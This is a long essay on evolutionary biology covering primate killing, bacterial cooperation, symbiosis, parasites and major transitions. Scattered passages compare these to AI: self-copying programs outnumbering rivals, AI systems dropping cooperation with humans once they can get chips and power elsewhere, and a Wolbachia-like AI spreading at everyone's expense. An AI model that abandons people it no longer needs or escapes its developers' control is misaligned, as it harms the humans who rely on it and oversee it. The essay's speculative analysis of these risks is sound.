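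In *Origins of violence*, Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026) object to adding different kinds of killing together, because an adult that kills an infant takes much less risk than one that attacks another adult, and usually gains something different. Among 100 group-living primate species, they found evidence of infanticide in 65%, of adults killing adults from other groups in 22%, and of adults killing adults from their own group in 19%. Primates that chased, threatened and bit each other more often were not clearly more likely to kill. The data on killing show only whether it has ever happened in a species, so a species with one known case counts the same as one that kills every year.

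Premise 2, that selfish competitors tend to become aggressive, covers both biting and killing, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the other. A low death rate also doesn't show that selection favours gentleness. A population of Maynard Smith and Price's Retaliators would have very few deaths, even though every animal in it was ready to fight back.

### What chimpanzees gain by killing

Primatologists have argued for decades about whether selection favored killing in chimpanzees or whether killing is a by-product of aggression made worse by human disturbance, such as logging, hunting or researchers handing out food. Wilson, Boesch and colleagues tested the two explanations in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (2014), using records from nearly every long-term study of chimpanzees and bonobos, the two species of the genus *Pan*.

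| | Chimpanzees | Bonobos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Communities | 18 | 4 |
| Years of study, added across communities | 426 | 92 |
| Killings observed | 58 | 0 |
| Killings inferred | 41 | 0 |
| Killings suspected | 53 | 1 |

The highest rate of killing was at Ngogo in Uganda, a relatively undisturbed forest where nobody had fed the chimpanzees, and there were no killings at Bossou in Guinea, the site people had altered most. If human disturbance caused the killings, we would expect the opposite. The other evidence fits the explanation that chimpanzees kill to remove rivals. Males made up 92% of the attackers. Of the 99 victims in observed and inferred cases, 62 came from other communities, even though chimpanzees meet their own group every day and their neighbours only rarely. In killings between communities, attackers typically outnumbered defenders by eight to one.

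Wilson and colleagues also compared statistical models of how many killings each community committed. The best one used only the number of adult males and the population density, and the evidence favoured it 6.8 times as strongly as a model based on human impact. But this result depends on which communities and killings are counted. When they left out Ngogo, only density clearly mattered, and when they added suspected killings, only the number of males did. Later evidence from Loango in Gabon complicates the result further. According to *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees*, a community there had only seven or eight adult males and a low density, but killed 0.8 neighbours a year, more than any other long-studied community except Ngogo. The pattern of who attacks whom is much better evidence than the comparison between sites.

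Even a clear pattern doesn't prove that the killers leave more offspring. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, looked for direct evidence of this at Ngogo. Between 1998 and 2008, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 chimpanzees from neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area to the northeast. In 2009 they moved into that area, which enlarged their territory by 22%.

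Ngogo's females gave birth to 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after it. The chance that an infant would die before the age of three fell from 41% to 8%. At those rates, about 9 of the 15 earlier infants and 34 of the 37 later ones would reach that age. The males who did nearly all the killing also benefited, because males of the community fathered all of its young.

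Wood and colleagues found that the trees at Ngogo bore no more fruit after the expansion than before, so heavier fruiting does not explain the result. They suggest that the females ate better because they had more land, and that fewer hostile neighbours were left to kill their infants. But the study compares one community before and after one event. If the three years before the expansion were unusually bad for infants, some of the improvement would have come anyway. The study also measured the benefit to the community as a whole. A male who stayed at home while others did the killing would have shared the new land, so it is still unclear why selection would favour those who took part.

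*Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same community later split gradually into two groups, one of which then raided the other. According to the University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026), the community was cohesive for the first two decades of research, began to polarise in 2015 and had split permanently by 2018. At least 24 chimpanzees have died in the attacks, including seven adult males. One possible cause of the split is that several chimpanzees who had linked the two sides had already died for unrelated reasons.

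Such splits are very rare. Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’* gives an estimate of one per community every 500 years. In the earlier case, at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, males of one faction killed all six males of the other over four years, according to Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*. Sceptics could blame people for that split, because researchers had been feeding the Gombe chimpanzees, but that explanation doesn't apply to Ngogo. The new case is striking because the killers and their victims had once lived in the same group, so they went from companions to enemies without any change in their genes or species.

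### Bonobos fight more often than their reputation suggests

Wilson and colleagues found no observed or inferred killings by bonobos in 92 years of study, where about 21 would be expected if bonobos killed at the chimpanzees' average rate. The difference was statistically clear only for eastern chimpanzees, because western chimpanzees kill much less often.

Neighbouring bonobo groups cooperate as well as avoid killing one another. Samuni and Surbeck (2023), in *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos*, studied two communities totalling 31 adults at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Over two years the communities met nearly 100 times and spent 20% of their time together, according to Science News' *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with unrelated members of other groups*. Interactions between members of different communities made up 10% of all grooming, 6% of food shares and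 15% of alliances against a third animal. Bonobos who cooperated a lot within their own community sought out neighbours who did the same. But only 14% of those who shared food with a neighbour got any back during the study, so prompt reciprocation can't fully explain the cooperation.

The first documented death of a bonobo infant after an attack between groups involved the same two communities. In August 2024, four females and a male from one community chased Rose, a female from the other, out of a fruiting tree and attacked her on the ground. Fifteen minutes later, a juvenile from the attackers' community was carrying Rose's 52-day-old daughter. Two other members of the juvenile's family then took the infant in turn, one roughly and one with care, and the infant died the next day. In *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*, Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues (2026)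 regard the death as a by-product of the attack, because observers saw no one attack the infant during the attack and the female who ended up with her tried to nurse her.

The pattern is different for ordinary fighting. In *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024) followed male bonobos at Kokolopori and male chimpanzees at Gombe, and found that male bonobos were aggressive towards each other more often. Their rate was 2.8 times the chimpanzees' rate, and about three times as high for hitting, kicking and biting alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Male bonobos, close human relatives long thought to be peaceful*. In both species, the more aggressive males mated more.

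Bonobos may not be the more aggressive species in general. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, cite another comparison in the wild, in which chimpanzee males at Kalinzu had more physical fights than bonobo males at Wamba. Their own study of 22 zoo groups found no overall difference in aggression between the species, but large differences between groups of the same species. Chimpanzee males directed more of their aggression at females, while bonobo females directed more of theirs at males. Zoo groups cannot raid neighbouring groups, so the study provides little evidence about killing.

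### Why the two apes differ

The primatologist Richard Wrangham, one of Wilson's co-authors, calls his explanation the imbalance-of-power hypothesis. Chimpanzees split up to look for food, so a large party from one community sometimes comes across a lone member of another. Eight chimpanzees can kill one with little danger to themselves, whereas the hawks in the Hawk-Dove game faced an equal risk of injury. Each death also weakens the neighbours, which makes the next attack safer and their land easier to take.

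Food supply could explain why bonobos offer fewer such opportunities. Chimpanzee females often forage alone when fruit is scarce. Bonobos live where food is steadier, so their females stay in larger groups all year and are rarely alone, according to *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*. Bonobos also have no gorillas to compete with. Party size may explain part of the difference among chimpanzees too. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* links more reliable food to larger parties and more evenly matched encounters. It also notes that killings at Taï, in the west, stayed rare even when its communities were bigger and more crowded, though density alone would have predicted more of them.

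Bonobo males also seldom form alliances with each other, and coalitions of females keep aggressive males in check. Mouginot has suggested that the lack of male alliances is why bonobo males fight so often. A chimpanzee who starts a fight may have to face his opponent's allies as well, whereas a bonobo usually faces only one male, so starting a fight is less risky for him.

But safety in numbers can't be enough to cause killing. Five bonobos had Rose on the ground, but she was feeding again within three hours. Attackers also need something to gain, and bonobo males may gain less from a neighbour's death. *Comparisons of between-group differentiation in male kinship between bonobos and chimpanzees* points out that bonobo females are sexually receptive for longer, so males have less reason to seek mates elsewhere, and that groups that feed together have less need to defend land.

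All these explanations are plausible, and they probably work together, with steadier food allowing females to form alliances. Comparing the two species can't separate the explanations, because bonobos differ from chimpanzees in all these ways at once. Comparisons among chimpanzee communities are more useful, and they support party size as an explanation better than the number of males, though Loango remains unexplained.

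### Reactive and planned aggression

Wrangham also distinguishes two kinds of aggression that a single count of fights would combine. Reactive aggression is an immediate response to a threat or provocation, such as a male lashing out at a rival who comes too close. In planned aggression, such as an ambush, the attacker has a goal and waits for a good opportunity.

Selection can push reactive and planned aggression in different directions. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham argues that selection against reactive aggression intensified in our ancestors shortly before 300,000 years ago, once they could plan together to kill a violent bully safely. Hot-tempered people then left fewer descendants. On this account, humans became calmer in everyday life but no less capable of organised violence.

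It is unclear how far other animals plan their killings. Majolo and colleagues think that most primates kill adults when they happen to find one alone, though chimpanzees may be an exception. Male chimpanzees patrol their borders quietly and stop to listen for neighbours, which looks more like searching for a chance to attack than a burst of temper.

The distinction also matters for a popular theory that bonobos domesticated themselves because females chose gentler males. Mouginot's finding that the more aggressive males mated more is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this theory. Brian Hare, who helped develop it, conceded to The New York Times (2024) that parts of it need refinement, but added, "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't."

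Chimpanzees and bonobos evolved by natural selection from a common ancestor, and both compete for food and mates. Together, the bonobos and the chimpanzees at Ngogo are evidence against a general law that selection makes competitors either lethal or peaceful. Humans are equally related to both species, so people can pick whichever ape suits their view of human nature. The anthropologist Joan Silk warns in *Good neighbors* (2023) against reconstructing our ancestors from bonobos alone, and chimpanzees are no better as a sole model.

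The chimpanzee evidence adds another condition that favours fighting: the attackers greatly outnumber their victim. A program that can copy itself may be able to outnumber a rival at any time. But that evidence doesn't show whether the program would gain anything by destroying the rival rather than trading with it or ignoring it.

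## When unrelated organisms help each other

Bacteria are good subjects for studying how often neighbouring organisms would do better by trading, which a count of killings doesn't show. Researchers can grow hundreds of combinations of species and measure whether each species does better or worse alongside others than alone.

### How often bacteria help each other

In 2012 Kevin Foster and Thomas Bell published a survey of bacteria from pools of rainwater in the hollows of beech trees. According to Micro Bites' *Competition is the rule in culturable microbes* (2021), they grew 683 cultures in an experiment with 72 species and 480 in another with 32. Some cultures held one species and others a mixture. Foster and Bell measured how much carbon dioxide each culture gave off, as a sign of how well it was growing. Two species that help each other should give off more together than the sum of what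 they give off alone. The great majority of pairs gave off less than that sum, and fewer than 10% showed signs of mutual help.

Nine years later, Kehe, Ortiz and colleagues (2021), in *Positive interactions are common among culturable bacteria*, seemed to find the opposite. They combined 20 strains of soil bacteria in tiny droplets with 40 foods, most of them a single source of carbon such as a sugar or an amino acid. A fluorescent label let them measure each partner's growth separately, which a carbon dioxide reading for the whole culture can't do. The 20 strains form only 190 pairs, but the team made 180,408 measurements, mostly by testing each pair in both directions, on every food, about ten times.

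Ortiz Lopez (2021), in *Bacterial Interspecies Interactions and Microbial Community Assembly*, breaks the results down for cultures in which at least one of the two strains could grow alone:

| Relation | Effect on the two strains | Share of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | Both harmed | 35% |
| Parasitism | One helped, one harmed | 22% |
| Amensalism | One harmed, one unaffected | 18% |
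| Commensalism | One helped, one unaffected | 14% |
| Neutralism | Neither affected | 6% |
| Mutualism | Both helped | 5% |

At least one strain gained in 41% of cases, at least one lost in 75%, and both gained in 5%. Kehe and his colleagues compared the 41% with the earlier figure of under 10%. But as Palmer and Foster (2022) point out in *Bacterial species rarely work together*, the earlier figure counted only pairs in which both species gained. The comparable new figure is 5%, which is lower. More than half of the "positive" cases were parasitisms, in which one strain gained at the other's expense.

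Palmer and Foster also collected counts from other habitats. Among 12 species from the mouse gut, none of the 66 pairs helped each other. Mutual help made up about 6% of interactions in a study of human gut bacteria and about 2% in bacteria living inside nematode worms. Foster is defending his own earlier result, but these counts come from other laboratories.

### Why the same bacteria can help or harm

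The food supply strongly affects whether strains compete or help each other. On the sugar galactose, 53% of the pairs that Ortiz Lopez describes competed, and only 20% included any help. On uridine, a building block of RNA, 11% competed and 56% included some help. Strains that couldn't grow on a given food alone nearly always did better with a vigorous partner (85% of cases), probably because they could live on what it released. They also had no growth to lose, so a partner couldn't make them do worse. Surveys that use only strains able to grow alone can record harm but miss this kind of help.

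Whether two species help each other can also depend on their relative numbers at the start. *The initial inoculation ratio regulates bacterial coculture interactions and metabolic capacity* describes experiments that grew *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas putida* together on many carbon sources. When the cultures began with equal numbers of each, 46% of the interactions were positive. When one species began with a thousand times as many cells as the other, 7% or 30% were positive, depending on which species was more numerous.

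Mutual help between bacteria is uncommon in most surveys, but some conditions make it common. Palmer and Foster describe a small community of bacteria in toxic metal-working fluid in which several species helped one another, but did so less when researchers added nutrients or more species. *A Review on the Interaction of Acetic Acid Bacteria and Microbes* cites a much larger study of 3,008 pairs, which classed 39.1% as mutualism and only 13.9% as competition, and found more mutualism under heat and other stress.

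Computer models suggest that many pairs of bacteria could either compete or cooperate, depending on the nutrients available. In *Competition and cooperation*, Solowiej-Wedderburn, Pentz and colleagues (2025) used two collections of models that predict a bacterium's growth from the chemical reactions its genes make possible. They drew 10,000 random pairs from each collection and simulated them with different sets of nutrients. In one collection 67% of pairs could do either, and in the other 87% could. Cooperation was more common when there were fewer kinds of nutrient, because one bacterium was then more likely to need something the other made. But they counted a pair as cooperative if both *could* grow faster together, and real bacteria may never release the substances needed for this.

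Bacteria also compete with less fighting than one might expect. In *Systematic profiling of growth interactions in human gut microbiome species*, Buyanbadrakh, Baland and colleagues (2026) grew gut bacteria in filtered liquid in which another strain had already grown. The used liquid cut growth by at least half in 25.1% of 1,224 tests and at least doubled it in 4.2%. When they added fresh nutrients, which also made the liquid less acidic, the share of harmful cases fell to 3.1%. Most of the harm therefore came from bacteria using up the nutrients or making the liquid more acidic. The method would miss weapons that work only on contact, and Palmer and Foster note that bacterial toxins often target other strains of the same species, which these surveys seldom include.

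The surveys probably understate cooperation in one respect. Most bacteria don't grow in the laboratory, and some may fail to grow because they depend on partners that the researchers left behind. A survey of species that can live alone will therefore include few of the closest partnerships.

### What stops a partner from cheating

One of those partnerships, between legumes and bacteria called rhizobia, feeds much of the world. Soybeans, clover and other legumes house the bacteria in small root swellings called nodules. The plant supplies carbon and other nutrients, and the rhizobia supply nitrogen in a form the plant can use (Momeni et al., 2013). Kinship can't explain why they help each other, because the plant and the bacteria are not related in any sense that matters to Hamilton's rule.

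It is puzzling that the bacteria supply the plant with nitrogen, because converting it from the air takes a lot of energy that they could spend on reproducing. A plant also usually houses several strains, all of which benefit if it is healthy. Suppose that supplying nitrogen reduces a strain's growth by 1 unit but makes the plant healthy enough to add 3 units of growth, shared equally among ten strains. The strain that supplied the nitrogen gets back 0.3 units and loses 0.7 overall, while each idle strain gains 0.3. If nothing else happened, idle strains would take over, even though every strain would then be worse off than if all of them supplied nitrogen.

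In 2003 Toby Kiers and her colleagues tested whether the plant prevents this. They took a strain that normally supplies nitrogen and stopped it from doing so by replacing the air around the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which contained almost no nitrogen to convert. The bacteria in the argon mixture were genetically the same as those in ordinary air, so genetic differences couldn't explain any difference in their success.

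Researchers prevented rhizobia from supplying nitrogen in whole plants, in half of a plant's roots, and in single nodules. In each case, these bacteria had about half the reproductive success of rhizobia that could supply it. The tests on half a root system and on single nodules are the most informative because the plant was still getting nitrogen from its other nodules, so a general shortage of nitrogen can't explain the difference. The plant seems to have reduced the supply of oxygen, which the bacteria need to live and multiply, to the rhizobia that provided no nitrogen.

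Halving a cheat's offspring is a heavy enough penalty to deter most cheating. If an idle strain saved enough energy to produce 30% more offspring, it would leave 130 for every 100 left by a working strain, but the penalty would reduce the 130 to 65. Cheating would benefit a strain only if it more than doubled the strain's offspring before the penalty. A plant that feeds productive nodules and starves the others gets more nitrogen for its sugar, so the penalty doesn't depend on the plant having any idea of fairness. But the penalty acts on nodules rather than on individual bacteria, so an idle strain that shares a nodule with a productive one could escape much of it.

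Soybeans have most of the control in that relationship, because the bacteria are shut inside nodules that the plant built. The exchange between plants and mycorrhizal fungi is more equal. These fungi grow into roots and bring them phosphorus from the soil. Each plant can host several fungi, and each fungus can connect to several plants. In 2011, Kiers and another group of colleagues reported that both sides favor the partners that provide more. They grew a relative of alfalfa with fungi that differed in how much phosphorus they delivered, gave the plants carbon dioxide containing a traceable form of carbon, and found that more of the carbon went to the fungi that delivered more phosphorus. They also ran the test in reverse, giving fungi access to roots with different amounts of sugar, and the fungi transferred more phosphorus to the roots with more sugar.

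This is close to the market that Miller and Drexler wanted for software, and it evolved without an owner, a currency or a court. But plants and fungi don't always reward each other in proportion to what they receive. In 2012, Florian Walder and colleagues grew flax and sorghum on a shared fungal network. The sorghum supplied most of the carbon, while the flax supplied little and received up to 94% of the nitrogen and phosphorus that the network delivered. The sorghum grew almost as well as it would have otherwise, so it may have been giving away carbon it could spare.

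Choosing partners also works only while each side needs what the other has. In 2015, Dylan Weese and colleagues tested rhizobia from a Michigan research station where some plots had received nitrogen fertiliser for 22 years. Clover grown with bacteria from the fertilised plots produced 17% to 30% less plant material than clover grown with bacteria from the unfertilised plots. The likely explanation is that plants with plenty of nitrogen in the soil gained less from rewarding the bacteria that supplied it best, so worse suppliers spread. This is the best biological support for Hendrycks's doubt that AI systems would keep cooperating with people who had nothing to offer them.

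### Passengers that share their host's offspring

An organism that can't choose or punish its partner may still be safe if the partner can reproduce only when the organism does. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of many insects, passes from mothers to their offspring in the egg. It doesn't normally pass through sperm, so it depends on daughters to carry it into later generations.

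In the 1980s biologists watched a *Wolbachia* infection spread through the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* in California. Infected females laid 15% to 20% fewer eggs in the laboratory than uninfected ones. The infection spread anyway because it reduces the offspring of females that don't carry it. When an uninfected female mates with an infected male, many of her eggs die, but if both parents are infected, the eggs survive.

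Let p be the share of flies with the infection, f the fraction of eggs that an infected female loses because of it, and h the fraction that an uninfected female loses if her mate is infected. An uninfected female then loses an average of hp, and the infection spreads when

hp > f.

If f is 0.15 and h is 0.5, the infection spreads once more than 30% of the flies carry it. Below that, uninfected females mate with infected males too rarely to lose more offspring than infected females lose from the infection itself.

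Once nearly every fly is infected, this advantage disappears, because there are hardly any uninfected females left to harm. *Wolbachia* variants then compete mainly with one another, and since they are passed on only in eggs, the variant whose hosts lay the most eggs spreads. Andrew Weeks and colleagues went back to the Californian flies and reported in 2007 that infected females now laid about 10% more eggs in the laboratory than uninfected ones. In roughly 20 years, the parasite had become beneficial to the females that carried it. The change seemed smaller in nature, but in the same direction.

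An inherited microbe can still harm its host, because their evolutionary interests match only where both reproduce through the same offspring. Some strains of *Wolbachia* in other insects kill male embryos. Males can't pass the bacterium on, since it doesn't travel in sperm, and their deaths may leave more food for their sisters, which can.

### Parasites do not always grow mild

A parasite strain that multiplies faster within each host can outbreed less harmful strains, even if the parasite species suffers. Biologists long believed that parasites would eventually do little harm to their hosts, since a parasite that kills its host has nowhere to live. Like the old explanation for why snakes don't bite their rivals, this argument wrongly assumes that evolution favors whatever is good for the species.

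Roy Anderson and Robert May set out a better account in 1982. In a population with plenty of susceptible hosts, the number of new infections that each infected host causes is

R₀ = β/(α + γ + μ),

where β is the rate at which it infects others, α is the rate at which the disease kills hosts, γ is the rate at which they recover, and μ is their death rate from other causes. Killing hosts more slowly always helps the parasite if nothing else changes. But a parasite that multiplies less may also be less infectious. Suppose a lethal strain infects 0.5 new hosts a day for 10 days, a middling one 0.4 a day for 25 days, and a mild one 0.1 a day for 40 days. They cause 5, 10 and 4 new infections, so the middling strain spreads best, whether or not its hosts recover in the end.

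The myxoma virus fits this account well. The Australian authorities released it in 1950 to reduce the country's enormous rabbit population, and the original strain killed more than 99% of the laboratory rabbits that caught it. Within a few years, the most common strains in the wild killed 70% to 95%. Mosquitoes carry the virus from the sores on one rabbit to the next, and a rabbit that takes several weeks to die gives them more time to bite than one that dies in ten days. The newer strains were mild only compared with the original, though textbooks often cite them as proof that parasites become mild.

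The rabbits evolved too. Those with some genetic resistance survived and bred, and as resistance spread, a virus of middling strength made rabbits less ill and presumably spread less well. By the 1990s the virus had become more dangerous again, at least to rabbits without resistance. In 2017 Peter Kerr and colleagues infected such rabbits in the laboratory with the original virus and with samples from the 1950s and the 1990s. Most of the 1990s samples caused a highly lethal collapse of the immune system, resembling septic shock, that the 1950s samples had not caused.

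Even a middling strain needs some rabbits to survive, but a parasite that can live in several species doesn't depend on any one of them. The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of amphibians, through which they absorb water and salts. Ben Scheele and colleagues concluded in 2019 that chytrid fungi had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of which were presumed extinct. Other researchers objected in 2020 that the evidence for many of the species was too thin to support such a precise total. But few dispute that the fungus has destroyed whole species. It can do so without dying out because it persists in others, such as the American bullfrog, that carry it without much harm.

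Some frogs in Panama have since begun to recover. In 2018 Jamie Voyles and colleagues found that the fungus there was as deadly as it had been almost a decade earlier, but that some of the frogs had better defences than before. A parasite and its surviving hosts may therefore come to coexist because the hosts have become more resistant, rather than because the parasite has become milder.

Most diseases don't exterminate their hosts, but here, as with the mergers of cells, biologists see mainly the pairs that survived.

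### Whether hardship makes plants help each other

Kropotkin thought that harsh weather favoured mutual aid. Ecologists can test this fairly directly in plants by removing a plant's neighbours and seeing whether it does better or worse. In mild conditions, neighbours mostly compete with it for light, water and nutrients. In a desert, a shrub may also shade a seedling that would otherwise dry out, and on a salt marsh, plant cover slows the evaporation that leaves salt in the soil. In 1994, Mark Bertness and Ragan Callaway proposed that such help becomes more common, relative to competition, as conditions get harsher, which ecologists call the stress-gradient hypothesis.

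In 2013, Qiang He, Mark Bertness and Andrew Altieri combined 727 tests from around the world of the idea that plants help each other more in harsh conditions. As stress increased, neighbours went from reducing a plant's chance of survival to improving it. For growth and reproduction, stress only weakened competition. Stress made no difference in some cases, but none of the groups of studies they compared showed an overall shift towards competition.

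So the average plant under stress is more likely to survive because of its neighbours, but it may still grow larger without them. This falls well short of mutual aid, because the shrub usually gives up nothing to provide shade, and the seedling may later compete with it for water. Since the shrub would save nothing by withholding shade, this kind of help can be common without the safeguards that soybeans need.

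Later work has cast doubt on how far the pattern extends. Richard Michalet and colleagues argued in 2014 that help can collapse, or turn back into competition, in the harshest places. Where hardly any rain falls, for example, a seedling may lose more from the water a shrub takes than it gains from the shrub's shade. Johannes Metz and Katja Tielbörger then studied shrubs and the small annual plants around them along a rainfall gradient in Israel. The shrubs' effect changed from harmful at wetter sites to slightly helpful at drier ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But at the same sites, it was more harmful in drier years than in wetter ones. The effect hardly changed when the researchers reduced or increased the rainfall themselves.

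Many studies of whether plants help each other more in harsh conditions only compare places, which is a serious problem. Dry and wet sites have different species, which have had thousands of years to adapt, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen to a given community if its conditions became harsher. Hardship seems to favour help only when a neighbour relieves the specific shortage or stress that is killing the plant.

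### What keeps a partnership going

Help that takes nothing from the helper, like a shrub's shade or a bacterium's waste, needs no protection. When helping uses up the helper's resources, it lasts only if something makes up for the loss, and the examples above suggest what that can be.

The most basic requirement is that the helper gets something in return that it can't easily get elsewhere. Repeated dealings can keep unrelated partners from cheating each other, but only while each still needs the other. The fertilised clover plots show that this need can disappear slowly and unnoticed. AI systems need people to supply chips and electricity only as long as they can't get them another way.

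Choosing a partner requires alternatives and a way to compare them. A root can respond to the phosphorus it receives, which is hard to fake, but the users of an AI system may keep one that only seems useful. Punishment also requires a way to compare partners, and it must harm the cheat more than cheating benefits it. Companies can withdraw a bad model far more thoroughly than a soybean can starve a nodule, provided they notice the fault and control all the copies.

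A host has much less need to monitor a symbiont that reproduces only when the host does, because a symbiont that harms its host also harms itself. An AI system that spread only when its owner prospered would resemble *Wolbachia* in this respect, and selection would tend to make it useful to its owner. But *Wolbachia* became common by killing the eggs of flies that didn't carry it. Such an AI system could likewise serve its owner very well and still spread at the expense of everyone else.

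## How competing units became one organism

The insect cells that house *Wolbachia* also contain mitochondria, which descend from a bacterium that settled inside another cell well over a billion years ago. *Wolbachia* still occasionally moves to a new host species, but mitochondria can no longer live outside their host cells. In 1995, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry grouped this merger with several other "major transitions" in evolution. They noted that units that could reproduce independently before such a transition could reproduce only as parts of a larger unit after it.

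Their list had eight entries. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* describes the main complaint about it, which is that the entries don't all belong together. For example, the list includes human language, but people who learned to talk did not become parts of a larger organism. Biologists now concentrate on the cases that fit the description, including these four:

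| Before | After | What can still spread at the expense of the whole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate genes | Chromosomes | Genes that make extra copies of themselves |
| A bacterium and its host | A complex cell | Mitochondria that multiply faster but supply less energy |
| Single cells | Animals, plants and fungi | Cancers |
| Solitary insects | Colonies with workers | Workers that lay their own eggs |

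### What mitochondria gave up

The host was probably an archaeon, a microbe that looks like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. Today the cell partly breaks down its food, and its mitochondria use oxygen to extract more energy from what remains. This lets the cell make about 30 molecules of ATP, its main fuel, from each molecule of glucose, instead of the two it would make without mitochondria. Nobody knows what the partners first exchanged. William Martin and Miklós Müller suggested in 1998 that the bacterium gave off hydrogen and the host lived on it.

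The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost its independence gradually. When a mitochondrion broke open, pieces of its DNA sometimes ended up among the host's own genes. At first such a gene was a spare copy, but once the host could make the protein from it and send the protein back to the mitochondria, the mitochondria no longer needed the original. A mitochondrion that lost the gene did just as well and had less DNA to copy. Free-living bacteria usually have thousands of genes, while human mitochondria have 37, only 13 of which code for proteins. The genes for the other thousand or so proteins that mitochondria use are in the cell's nucleus. None of these losses did immediate harm, but together they made it impossible for mitochondria to leave the host, which is why Rainey finds the precedent worrying for a merger of humans and AI.

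Mitochondria can still compete with one another, because a cell contains many of them and each copies its own DNA. If both parents passed on mitochondria, a variant that multiplied quickly but supplied little energy could spread from one family line to another. In most animals only the mother passes them on, so the variant stays in one female line and declines along with it. But maternal inheritance creates a different conflict. In many flowering plants, some mitochondrial genes prevent the plant from making pollen, which hardly affects the genes' own transmission because pollen rarely carries mitochondria.

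### Starting from one cell

A body that grows from a single cell avoids most conflict between its cells, because they are clones. Their relatedness is 1, so under Hamilton's rule a cell should give up its own reproduction whenever the other cells gain more reproduction than it loses. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, concludes that the first multicellular bodies had no internal conflict to overcome.

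Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, bred many-celled clusters from baker's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. They started ten genetically identical populations in shaken tubes of broth. Each day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes, or after the first week spun them in a centrifuge to save time, and moved only the yeast at the bottom to fresh broth. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so this favoured yeast that stuck together. After 60 transfers, branching, snowflake-like clusters dominated all ten populations. In these clusters, daughter cells stayed attached to their mother cells.

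A snowflake reproduces when a branch breaks off. In one population, the average area of a cluster at reproduction tripled between the 14th and 60th transfers, from 3,042 to 9,075 square micrometres. More of its cells also began to kill themselves, although the researchers had selected only for fast sinking. The dead cells seem to have acted as weak points where branches could snap. When the researchers used a chemical to make more cells die, the clusters produced smaller offspring. Smaller offspring grow faster and a cluster can make more of them, so the dying cells were altruists that helped their clones.

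Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023), in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, took this much further. They put yeast engineered to form snowflakes through 600 daily rounds of growth and settling, or about 3,000 generations. In the five populations that couldn't use oxygen, the average radius of a cluster grew from 16 to 434 micrometres, a 20,000-fold increase in volume. The clusters grew from roughly 100 cells to 450,000. They also went from weaker than gelatin to as tough as wood, because their branches had become entangled. Clusters in populations that used oxygen grew only about six times as large, probably because competition for scarce oxygen limited their size.

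Snowflake yeast needs no special defence against internal cheats. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, the cells in each branch that breaks off descend from a single cell, so mutant cells soon end up in clusters of their own. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compared snowflakes with yeast whose separate cells clump together. Both kinds evolved to sink faster, but the clumping yeast's gain in fitness came almost entirely from faster cell growth, while the snowflakes' came mainly from better survival as groups.

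Being a clone doesn't protect a cluster from outsiders. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes another species of yeast, in which single cells attach themselves to snowflakes and sink with them, while growing faster than the snowflakes do. Snowflake yeast also hasn't completed a major transition. When Ratcliff and his colleagues separated its cells with an enzyme, each cell could still grow into a new cluster by itself.

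### Genes that break the rules

Sexual reproduction brings conflict back, because a parent passes on only one of its two copies of each gene to each offspring. Normally each copy has an equal chance of getting into an egg or sperm, so neither can spread by keeping the other out. A gene spreads mainly by helping the whole body reproduce.

Some genes break this rule. In house mice, a group of linked genes called the *t* haplotype disables sperm that don't carry it, so a male with one copy often passes it to more than 90% of his young. Mice with two copies usually die before birth or, if male, are sterile. Suppose a rare gene of this kind gets into 90% of its carriers' offspring but cuts the number of offspring by 40%. For every 100 young that another mouse has, a carrier has 60, and 54 of them inherit the gene. An ordinary gene would reach only 50 of the 100, so the harmful gene becomes more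 common even though every mouse that carries it has fewer young.

This harms the rest of the genome, so selection favours mutations elsewhere that restore even odds. But enforcement is far from complete. Nearly half of human DNA comes from transposons (stretches of DNA that can copy themselves into new places) and their remains. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* traces such genetic parasites to the first things that could copy themselves.

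### Policing in the beehive

A honeybee colony is a family rather than a clone, so its members have more to disagree about. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness to her own son is 0.5, and to her brother, the queen's son, 0.25. If the queen has mated with n unrelated males, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is

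1/8 + 1/(4n).

If the queen has one mate, a worker's average relatedness is 0.375 to her sisters' sons and 0.25 to her brothers, so she gains more from her sisters' sons. With two mates, the values are equal. With ten, which is typical of honeybees, her average relatedness to her sisters' sons is only 0.15. A honeybee worker would therefore benefit from laying eggs herself and destroying those of other workers.

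In 1989 the biologists Ratnieks and Visscher found that honeybee workers discriminate strongly against other workers' eggs. When they moved eggs between colonies with forceps, only about 2% of worker-laid eggs survived, compared with about 50% of queen-laid eggs. Policing that also destroyed half the queen's eggs would greatly harm the colony. However, most of the test colonies were unrelated to the eggs, and handling could have made the eggs seem foreign.

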